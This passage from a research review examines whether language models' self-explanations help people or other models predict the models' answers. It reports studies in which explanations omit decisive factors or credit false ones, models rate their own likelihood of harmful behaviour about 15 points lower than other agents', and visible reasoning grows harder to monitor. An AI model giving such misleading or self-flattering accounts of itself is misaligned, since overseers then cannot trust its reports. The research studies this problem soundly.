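Chen and colleagues let crowdworkers mark a question as unsimulatable if the explanation did not determine the model's answer. For example, the explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will say pigs can use chopsticks, provided the reader knows that pigs are omnivores, but "Omnivores can eat meat" does not determine what the model will say about pigs and chopsticks. Language models wrote the questions, which were meant to be simulatable, but the workers judged that only a little over half were.

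People do not always agree on whether an explanation is enough to predict a model's answer. One model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human compared their average lifespans. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", while others pointed out that the explanation gave no lifespan for either animal. Chen and colleagues therefore told workers to accept only answers that followed logically from the explanation, using common sense to fill in missing facts, but the workers still agreed only moderately.

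Simulation precision covers only the questions whose answers can be inferred from the explanation. An explanation that determines the answers to two questions out of ten has perfect precision if both inferences are right. Chen and colleagues also measure generality, which is how varied the answerable questions are, but a tester should also report how many questions the explanation leaves unanswered, since neither measure shows this.

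A test can get the benefits of both methods by asking two questions about each input: "Does the description tell you the output?" and "What is your best guess?" When the description leaves the output open, a reader who answers "no" and guesses wrong has at least recognised the gap, while one who answers "yes" is mistaken about what the description covers, even if the guess is right.

A test can also ask people how confident they are in each prediction, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with a five-point scale. It is important to compare the change in confidence with the change in accuracy, because a description that raises only confidence may lead people to check less. In Hong and Roth's study of 28 volunteers, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 with explanations, while accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. Asking for confidence as a percentage would be more informative,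 because the tester could check whether people who say they are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time.

### Raw and normalised gain

There are two common ways to express an improvement, where *before* and *after* are the shares of correct predictions:

raw gain = after − before

normalised gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

The normalised gain is the improvement divided by the largest possible improvement. If a reader's accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, or from 90% to 95%, the raw gain is 5 percentage points. The normalised gain is 0.1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, where the reader has eliminated half of the remaining errors.

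Mayne and colleagues use the same formula, but they compare accuracy with and without the explanation rather than before and after it. They used five language models as predictors and averaged the models' accuracies before calculating the gain. Practice is much less of a concern with language models than with a person who takes a test twice, so anyone applying the formula to people needs the comparison group described above.

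The order of averaging matters because the normalised gain becomes unstable when accuracy starts high. It can't exceed 1, but it has no fixed lower limit. Suppose one reader goes from 50% to 60% and another from 90% to 80%. Their normalised gains are 0.2 and −1, which average −0.4. But their average accuracy is 70% both times, so averaging the accuracies first gives a gain of zero.

Even a perfect reader may be unable to reach a normalised gain of 1, because a language model can give different answers to the same question and nobody can predict that variation. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this randomness limits the best possible gain to 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B. A tester should run each input to such a model several times to find out how predictable the model is.

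### How an average can hide harm

In a hypothetical test with 100 inputs, the description gives a careful reader enough information to work out the output for 60 of them and no information about the other 40.

| Inputs | Correct before | Correct after | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered (60) | 39 (65%) | 51 (85%) | +20 points | 0.57 |
| Not covered (40) | 23 (57.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | −10 points | −0.24 |
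| All (100) | 62 (62%) | 70 (70%) | +8 points | 0.21 |

The overall normalised gain is (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.21, which suggests that the description is modestly useful. But the reader now does worse on the 40 inputs it does not cover, as one would expect if they applied it too widely. If they had kept their original guesses on those 40 inputs, they would have got 51 + 23 = 74 right.

Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of inputs. If the description covered only 30% of the inputs the reader met at work, and accuracy on each kind stayed the same, overall accuracy would fall from 59.75% to 58.75%, and the description would do slightly more harm than good.

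One can also compare the reader with someone who always guesses the model's most common output. If that guess were right on 65 of the 100 inputs, the reader would have started below that level and finished only five correct answers above it. Measured from 65%, the normalised gain is 0.14 instead of 0.21. This comparison matters most for models whose outputs vary little. Mayne and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen 3 model almost always chose the same one of two answers, so anyone who had seen a few of its outputs could predict most of the rest without an explanation.

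A drop from 23 to 19 from one reader would be weak evidence. Seven of the 40 predictions might have changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. Ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. A real test needs several readers, and the researchers should decide which inputs the description covers before they see any predictions. Otherwise, they could sort the inputs to fit the result.

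It also helps to report how many predictions improved and how many got worse, as Hong and Roth (2026) do in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. In one case, the language model they used as a predictor correctly predicted another model's answer about a historical murder, then switched to a wrong prediction after reading that model's reasoning. If another prediction improved, the two changes could cancel out in an average.

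### Should a test ask for beliefs or predictions?

Researchers could ask people to state how they think the model works instead of testing their predictions. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) did both in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They randomly assigned each of 1,250 online workers in the United States to one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media.

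Participants looked at a feed that an algorithm had ranked, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Random guessing would score 50%. They never saw a description of the algorithm, but they also wrote down how they thought it worked.

Popowski and colleagues were testing a theory that people can predict an algorithm if and only if its underlying concept meets three conditions:

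- available: it comes to mind easily
- compact: people can treat it as a single idea
- aligned: people and the algorithm apply it in the same way

| The algorithm ranks posts by | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severe toxicity, as judged by a neural network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commas as a share of punctuation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writing quality, with the order reversed depending on likes | Yes | No | Yes |
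| Number of likes, with random noise added | Yes | Yes | No |

Average accuracy was 85% for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the rest. The two groups did not overlap, since the least predictable algorithm that met the conditions scored 79.6% and the most predictable of the others scored 61.6%. Mechanical complexity did not determine how predictable an algorithm was. People could predict a neural network that judged toxicity, but generally not a simple count of commas.

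The result for alignment is close to true by definition. If a person and an algorithm apply a concept differently, the person's predictions will often be wrong, and nobody can predict random noise. The result for availability is more interesting, because participants could have counted commas. The researchers also decided themselves which algorithms met each condition, and tested them only on political posts, so "if and only if" is stronger than the evidence supports.

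People who found the right rule had little trouble using it. Participants whose written account fully matched the algorithm predicted 97.5% of its choices, compared with 55% for those whose account was completely wrong. This suggests that a clear description could have helped many participants, perhaps just by telling them to look at the commas, but the study did not test this.

Yet 8% of participants, about 100 people, scored 80% or more with an account that was wrong or only weakly matched the algorithm. Only 133 people in the whole study had a largely or completely correct account, so at least two in five of the people who predicted well had a poor account of the algorithm.

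Luck can't explain many of these cases, since someone guessing on 30 questions would get 80% right less than once in a thousand attempts. The main reason was that different rules often gave the same ranking. One participant scored 87% by putting shorter posts first, although the algorithm used a formula involving likes, views and retweets. Two others got nearly every question right by ranking posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower, although their algorithm counted first-person pronouns.

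Many participants assigned to the "likes" algorithm mistakenly mentioned retweets, replies or views as well. In the pairs of posts the researchers examined, ranking by any of these gave the same order as ranking by likes. The mistake is harmless for someone who only wants to predict that feed, but it would matter to a developer who moved the algorithm to a site where popular posts got few replies.

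Predictions are a better main measure than written accounts of whether someone can anticipate a model's outputs, but they can't show that the person's reasons are right. Written accounts help reveal those reasons, but they are often too vague to test. One participant thought the ranking "had something to do with views, retweets, date posted" and two politicians, which isn't enough to predict whether a recent post would rank above a popular one. People may also know more than they can put into words, so a poor written account doesn't prove they lack a useful mental model.

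The order of the questions may matter too. In the moderated study of SHAP explanations by Chromik and colleagues, participants became less confident in their understanding after writing it down. It is probably safest to collect people's predictions before asking them to write down how they think the model works.

The tester can then choose new inputs for which the written account gives a different answer from the model. For the participant who relied on length, these would be pairs where the algorithm ranks the longer post higher. If the participant still chooses the shorter post each time, the original 87% came from a coincidence in the test posts. If they choose correctly, they must know something about the algorithm that their written account left out.

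## Do a language model's own explanations help people predict it?

Self-explanations usually help other language models predict the model that wrote them. The evidence that they help people is much weaker. In a small study, explanations made students much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate. None of the main studies tested working developers.

### How much explanations helped other models

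Mayne and colleagues collected answers and explanations from 18 models in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered two-option questions from seven datasets. In six of them, the models made predictions about people, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would leave, or whether someone in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000. In the seventh, they chose between two fatal crashes for a self-driving car with failed brakes.

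Five language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. They did this for 7,000 pairs of questions. These five models show the range of results:

| Model that wrote the explanations | Correct predictions without them | Correct predictions with them | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
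| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 0.31 | 5.8% |

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with normalised gains from 0.11 to 0.37. The most helpful explanations removed about a third of the errors, but the predictors still got nearly one answer in five wrong. Larger Qwen 3 models wrote more useful explanations than smaller ones, but the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families showed no such trend. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will explain itself better. The models all date from 2025, so the exact figures may differ for current ones.

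The normalised gain varied widely between tasks. It was 0.43 for diabetes and 0.06 for the car crashes. Explanations from every Gemma 3 model made predictions about the crashes worse, with a normalised gain of −0.30 for the 12B model.

Part of the benefit came from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they predicted too often that the model's answer would change. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to 18%, a drop of 17 percentage points, but the predictor's accuracy over all the questions rose by only 11 points. That figure averages the cases where the answer stayed the same with those where it changed, so explanations must have helped less when the answer changed. The same is true of the other four predictors. This limits how useful explanations are to developers, who often want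 to know which changes to an input would reverse a decision.

### Omission and false attribution

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. About 6% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The label is a little strong, because the predictors might have been wrong without the explanation too, and some of the models' answers vary at random.

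One kind of error in the paper's examples is a critical omission, in which the explanation leaves out something that affects the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked full time as an executive manager earned more than $50,000. Its explanation gave her occupation as the dominant factor and also discussed her hours, age, sex and education, but not her race or marital status. When the researchers changed only those two details, making her a divorced Black woman, the model predicted that she did not earn more than $50,000. A predictor given this explanation had predicted no change, because the occupation was the same.

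In a spurious attribution, the explanation credits a factor that does not drive the answer. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into a barrier, killing the four men in it, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. It chose to continue and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

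An omission makes a description underspecified. A careful reader of the income explanation could notice that it did not cover race or marital status, but a false attribution misleads even careful readers. Both errors can occur together, as when GPT-5.2's explanation included a rule the model did not follow and left out the sex of the victims.

The income question changed race and marital status together, so either one or the combination could have made the difference. Each model also answered each question only once, so chance may have affected the answers. Mayne and colleagues do not count how many errors were of each kind, so it is unclear how much of the problem is underspecification.

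In the income data, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. This suggests that the main problem was poor description of how the models used relevant facts, rather than explanations concealing social bias. A feature's influence on the answers was a poor guide to how often explanations were highly misleading. In the breast cancer data, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made such explanations 1.83 times as common, while changing the degree of malignancy, the most influential feature, made little difference.

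A model's stated confidence may be a better guide to how much its explanation helps with prediction. Explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 improved predictions by about 17 percentage points when it reported high confidence and 9 when it reported medium confidence. The other GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models showed a similar pattern, while results for the smaller open models were mixed. Across all 18 models, high-confidence answers were correct about as often as medium-confidence answers (57% and 58%).

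### What 28 students gained

In their January 2026 study, Hong and Roth tested people as well as language models. The 28 volunteers were bachelor's, master's and doctoral students. Most used language models often, but only two knew much about explanation methods. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without seeing its explanation and then after seeing it.

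Participants' accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and no comparison group repeated the test without explanations.

The researchers created the follow-up questions in seven ways, three of which simply had a language model write them:

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
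|---|---|---|
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Strengthens or weakens a word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Changes a condition, such as "If global sea level were 4,000 meters higher" | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by a language model (average of three sets) | 53% | 53% |

The result for changed conditions is the most worrying, because the volunteers did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, both before and after they read GPT-4's explanations. They seem to have misunderstood how GPT-4 responds to a changed condition, and the explanations did little to correct this.

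Language models' scores rose far more than the students' with the same kinds of explanation. Average gains were about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1, a stronger predictor. These gains may partly reflect more frequent guessing, because the models could decline to guess and the researchers counted that as a wrong answer. In one comparison, GPT-3.5 guessed on 57% of questions without explanations and 91% with them. Its overall score rose from 48% to 81%, while the accuracy of its guesses rose only from 84% to 88%. If that accuracy had not improved, the score would still have reached 77%. The students had to guess every time, so their scores could not rise in this way.

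### When an explanation covers the follow-up question

The students also wrote down how they made each prediction. Hong and Roth found that explanations helped when GPT-4 stated a criterion that the follow-up question tested. In one case, GPT-4 mentioned programmes that provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students in the United States. A volunteer used the eligibility condition to predict GPT-4's answer to a question about whether students are guaranteed lunch.

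Other follow-up questions changed a condition that the explanation had not addressed, so the students had no stable rule for predicting the answer. For example, GPT-4 had explained that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up changed one of the conditions, and a volunteer wrote that they were not sure whether GPT-4 would still give the same answer. The study required a yes or no anyway, so its accuracy figures don't reflect that this volunteer recognised the gap.

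Hong and Roth report that students could also abandon a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that did not settle the question. In one such case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would classify police work as dangerous, and made the wrong prediction.

An example from Mayne and colleagues shows how a stated criterion can help predict a model's answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been there for less than two years, while Claude's focused on her salary and position being low for her age and education. In the follow-up question, she had been at the company for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors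 got both answers right when they had each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

Here each explanation mentioned something that the follow-up question changed, so the reader could tell which way the answer would go. In the earlier income example, the explanation was much longer but mentioned neither of the features that changed. The length and fluency of an explanation therefore matter less than whether it covers the change the reader has in mind. Hong and Roth chose their cases to illustrate patterns and did not count them, so it is unclear how often an explanation contains the criterion a reader needs.

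### Self-explanations compared with feature attributions

Developers may be able to ask a model to explain itself or use a feature attribution. In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared the two methods on three small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model read a Wikipedia passage and answered a question about it. The study then used another language model, GPT-5-mini, instead of human participants to predict each model's answer to a second question about the same passage.

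The attribution method altered parts of the input to see how the answer changed. The researchers put the results into words with a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the range of improvements across the three models, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly:

| Explanation shown to GPT-5-mini | Improvement in percentage points |
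|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence, plus its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten more fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Neither attributions nor models' own explanations were consistently better. Whole-sentence attributions helped more than explanations the models wrote after answering, but step-by-step reasoning helped more than either. Single-word attributions were useless, probably because a word without its context fits too many accounts of what the model was doing. The fluent rewrites also did badly, which suggests that explanations shouldn't be judged by how well they read.

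In one case, a model noted in its step-by-step reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not an Office of Eastern Medicine. The second question asked when the Eastern office was founded. GPT-5-mini had predicted that the model would answer "1890", but after reading the reasoning it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The reasoning helped because, as with the school lunches, it happened to include what the second question tested.

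Step-by-step reasoning does not always help more than other explanations. In the January study, language models gained about as much from explanations written after the answer as from step-by-step reasoning. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more helpful than their reasoning, which was more than five times as long. The difference may come from the tasks. Mayne and colleagues told their models to list the factors that mattered, and the follow-up questions then changed some of those factors. A short justification of one answer about a Wikipedia passage is much less likely to mention what the next question is about.

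### Can people follow visible reasoning?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion, so a developer might read it to find which step led to a mistake. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such text influenced later ones.

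The researchers used reasoning from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 15 school mathematics problems. To test whether a sentence influenced a later "target" sentence, they deleted the earlier one, kept all the others, and had the model write the target again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. They turned off random sampling so that only the deletion could cause a change.

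The 80 participants were online recruits with at least a bachelor's degree. Each answered 50 questions, trying to pick the one of four earlier sentences that had influenced the target. They also saw how the target would begin without that sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Having a technical background, using AI frequently or spending longer on a question made no detectable difference.

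Pooling the participants' answers helped somewhat. The most popular answer was right on 40% of the 50 questions, and also on 40% of the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed. The paper's abstract gives 42% for those 25 questions, which must be an error because 42% of 25 is not a whole number.

One of the problems shows why the task is so hard. In it, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model began to plan what to work out first. An earlier sentence that repeats the length of the sprints would be a natural choice, but the model could presumably still find the length in the problem if that sentence were removed.

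The test measures whether people can identify how deleting one sentence affects another, not whether they can predict the model's final answer. It can also miss information that the model uses if that information is available in two places. Levy and colleagues provide good evidence that developers should not assume visible reasoning shows what caused what. But even when people fail this test, the text can still help them predict the model, as the gains from step-by-step reasoning in the June comparison show.

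Reasoning may even contain information that ordinary reading misses. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained forecasters to read one piece of reasoning and predict how often the model would repeat its answer and which parts of the question would change the answer if removed. The forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning without special training. The comparison favours the forecasters, because each started as a copy of the model it was predicting. But they did worse when the researchers removed the reasoning, so it must have contributed something. It is unknown whether people could learn to spot the same patterns.

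Developers may also have less reasoning to read in future. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Is the explanation about this particular model?

When Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models, most of the benefit remained. Average normalised gains for the five families ranged from 0.30 to 0.36 with a model's own explanations and from 0.28 to 0.33 with explanations from other families.

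Explanations from other model families kept between 88% and 95% of the benefit of a model's own explanations. Mayne and colleagues take this small but consistent difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The June comparison found a larger difference. Step-by-step reasoning from Llama improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 percentage points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2, so about three quarters of the benefit carried over.

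Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found even less self-knowledge when they asked models to forecast their own behaviour. Six small and medium-sized models, and three frontier models with and without reasoning, estimated how often they would behave in certain ways across nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, separately for each academic subject.

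The researchers then compared these estimates with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates followed the rates perfectly, and 0 that they had no linear relationship with them:

| Source of the estimate | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself, given its results in other situations | 0.19 |
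| The model itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' estimates about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 compared with 0.24). This comparison slightly favours the average, because averaging cancels out some of the errors in individual estimates. Taken one at a time, the estimates matched the behaviour of the model that made them (0.27) about as well as the behaviour of other models (0.25). This still suggests the models were mostly describing AI assistants in general.

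The models differed from each other, so there was model-specific behavior for their explanations to describe. In the evaluations of how well agents follow policies, most of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model. The tests of ability showed hardly any model-specific variation, since the models largely had difficulty with the same subjects.

The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was to make its answers more flattering. In the six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models gave estimates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when the models saw the exact questions. A developer who asks a model whether it would lie under pressure should therefore give little weight to a reassuring answer. Blandfort and Pawar suggest asking about AI agents in general instead if developers can't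 measure the behaviour directly.

These results are compatible with the favourable ones, because a forecast covers a model's behaviour across many situations, while a self-explanation concerns one answer. A model could correctly report that short tenure mattered for one employee but fail to predict how often it gives in to users who disagree. But both forecasts and self-explanations draw heavily on knowledge that models share, so a developer who wants to know how two similar models differ may learn little by asking them.

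Training can somewhat improve a model's predictions of its own behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, some of the predictions improved, but the improvement did not carry over to other evaluations. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

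## Can a language model stand in for the person in these tests?

A language model can often show whether a description contains information that helps with prediction, but it is much less reliable for predicting what a particular person will conclude from that description. Researchers use the term "simulator" for the person or language model that makes the predictions in these tests.

Hiring people to act as simulators is expensive. In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues hired only crowdworkers who had answered at least 9 of 11 qualifying questions correctly. Three workers judged each follow-up question, and each explanation on one dataset had ten follow-up questions, so a single explanation took 30 judgements. A language model can make thousands of these judgements in a day. Human studies are also hard to repeat, while anyone can rerun an open model with the same prompt years later.

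Researchers can prompt a simulator or train one. A prompted simulator receives instructions, the description and a new input, and predicts the target model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the trained form. Researchers train one model with explanations and another without, then compare the two on the same test set. The dog photo simulations described earlier also used trained algorithms.

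A trained simulator may learn to use patterns in the explanations that no person would notice. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers have usually treated tests with trained predictors as tests of faithfulness. A prompted simulator reads the description more as a person would, but its own knowledge of the subject causes other problems.

### How closely simulators agree with people

Chen and colleagues compared prompted simulators with their crowdworkers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

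| Task of the model being predicted | Two people | GPT-3 and a person | GPT-4 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes-or-no questions | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with the workers about as well as they agreed with each other. On the second task it agreed with them slightly better, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that its judgements were less noisy than theirs. But the workers agreed so little on that task that matching them was not difficult. They also had to infer only what followed logically from the explanation, so we can learn little from this result about someone who fills a gap with a guess, as P1 did with the SHAP chart.

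Agreement was lower with the 28 students in the study by Hong and Roth. GPT-3.5's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, while random guessing would match about half the time. GPT-4.1, the stronger simulator, matched the students no more often, averaging 57% in both cases.

Agreement was lowest on questions that changed a condition, where the students did worse than guessing. GPT-3.5 matched their predictions on 35% of these questions without explanations and 30% with them. Across the full set of such questions about GPT-4, GPT-3.5 was right about 80% of the time when it gave an answer. A simulator that predicts well will disagree with people wherever they are wrong, and a test for misleading descriptions needs to find those cases. The pattern was not consistent, though, since GPT-4.1's agreement with the students on the same questions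 rose from 34% to 60%. Each agreement figure comes from only about 50 questions.

### Agreement on which explanation is best

A simulator might misjudge how well people will do and still rank explanations correctly. Suppose people score 70% with one chart and 60% with another, while a simulator scores 90% and 85%. The simulator's scores are 20 and 25 points too high, but they still rank the better chart first because the two errors differ by less than the 10-point gap between people's scores. If the simulator scored 80% and 85% instead, its errors would differ by 15 points and the ranking would be wrong.

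Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested this idea with 14 models and adapted versions of five human studies. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the simulator reproduces the human ranking or trend and −1 if it reverses it:

| What the explanations were for | Average correlation | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading people to watch a film | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
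| Teaching people about blood alcohol | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Helping people use AI advice about incomes | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Helping healthcare professionals improve a model | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Persuading rejected loan applicants to act | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

The overall average correlation was 0.65. This is encouraging, but three of the studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, and half give a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human order, so a single result of 0.5 means very little. People's scores also sometimes differed little between conditions. In the blood alcohol study, they were 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%.

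The study closest to a developer's work involved 70 healthcare professionals, who used different dashboards to edit a model's training data. GPT-5 mini ranked the dashboards in the same order as the human results. Claude Opus 4.8's ranking had a correlation of −0.50 with the human one, although it had matched the human order perfectly for teaching and for AI advice. That figure is highly uncertain, but it is a good reason not to assume that a simulator that works for one task will work for another. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulators to complement human tests and do not expect them to replace those tests.

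### How a simulator can bypass the explanation

A simulator can also score well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models that classify text, such as biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. The simulators were four open models: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B.

In the fullest version of the test, a simulator saw 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted the classifier's output for 20 new texts. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the classifier was wrong on half the texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct category would score only about 50%.

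Explanations made little difference to the simulators' scores. Lists of words describing concepts inside the classifier generally raised three simulators' scores by one to three percentage points. Word-importance scores from LIME reliably helped only Qwen, and written rationales reliably helped none. Llama did worse with most kinds of explanation.

One possible reason is that the explanations contained little useful information. Poché and colleagues suspect instead that the simulators mostly classified the texts themselves, because this was easier than working out what the classifier would do. They report several findings that fit this account:

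- With only the task and the category names, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets. Matching all the classifier's correct outputs would give 50%, so they must have matched at least 40% of its errors as well. They knew nothing about the classifier, so they presumably found the same texts confusing.
- Any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction 77–90% of the time, even when one of them contained no examples or explanations.
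- On film reviews from IMDB, simulators that saw only the category names chose the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time. But whatever the prompt, simulators matched the classifier only 45–53% of the time.
- For a group of medical professions, one method described "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed academic words such as "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods scored 71.2%.

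Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most with emotions that are easily confused, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators could rely less on their own knowledge. Poché and colleagues note that these results don't prove the simulators ignored the explanations.

Hiding the category names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0", prevents the simulator from simply classifying the text, but an explanation can then raise the score by revealing what Class_0 means. To show this, Poché and colleagues wrote an explanation that only named the hidden category and contained nothing about how the classifier makes decisions. It scored 2.2 points above the best real method and 13.8 points above no explanation.

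They recommend several controls:

| Control | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Include many inputs that the target model gets wrong | Simulators score well by giving the correct answer |
| Add an explanation that only reveals the hidden labels | Leaked labels look like a good explanation |
| Use new tasks, or ones with easily confused categories | Simulators already know how to do the task |
| Use several simulators and report each one separately | The result depends on the choice of simulator |
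| Repeat the test on many samples and report the size of the gain | A tiny gain looks important because it is statistically significant |

They also advise using more capable simulators. That makes sense for testing whether an explanation contains information, but the students' results give no reason to think that a more capable simulator is more like a person. Swapping in another model's explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did, would be a useful extra check.

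The simulators in this study were small, did not reason before answering and worked mostly on familiar tasks. Larger models may make more use of the text they are given.

### Why the verdict depends on the reader

Strong simulators do seem to use explanations, because bad explanations make their predictions worse. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real user requests. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than `max`, then adds `min`. Gemma incorrectly gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11.

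Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. An AI agent investigating the cause renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, and the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently led Gemma to treat the parameters as the limits of the range.

The agent investigated thousands of such behaviours, editing the prompt to test possible causes. The researchers turned these edits into yes-or-no questions about whether the edit would change the behaviour. The answer was "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was 15 points or less.

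Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, answered these questions about two Qwen models, once with only the conversation and once with the Qwen model's own explanation added. The original models' explanations did not improve any simulator's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the Qwen models on the agent's investigation reports, which paired each cause with the experiments that supported it. The trained models' explanations improved the weak simulators' predictions but made the strong simulators' predictions worse.

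Karvonen and colleagues attribute the harm to explanations that were confident and specific but often wrong. Some invented numbers show how the same text can have opposite effects. Suppose that anyone who follows the explanation will be right 70% of the time:

| Simulator | Correct from the conversation alone | Correct if it follows the explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 55% | 70% | +15 points |
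| Strong | 85% | 70% | −15 points |

The same explanation would seem helpful to a researcher who used only the weak simulator and misleading to one who used only the strong simulator. Each conclusion would be correct for the simulator used. The strong simulator could avoid the harm by detecting when the explanation was wrong, but the strongest simulators in this study evidently did not do this well enough.

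A weak simulator can also make a good explanation look useless. The conversations were often long, and an explanation might not mention the exact edit in the question, so the simulator had to work out how the explanation related to the edit. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that weak simulators may have failed to do this even when the explanation was largely correct.

These results differ from the consistent gains that Mayne and colleagues found with untrained models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, since most of the earlier questions were about short lists of facts, while their own were about odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

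No people took part in this experiment. An engineer who has worked with a model for months might respond more like the strong simulator, and a new colleague more like the weak one, but this is only a guess. It suggests that a test should match the reader's existing knowledge as well as their general ability.

### What a developer may conclude

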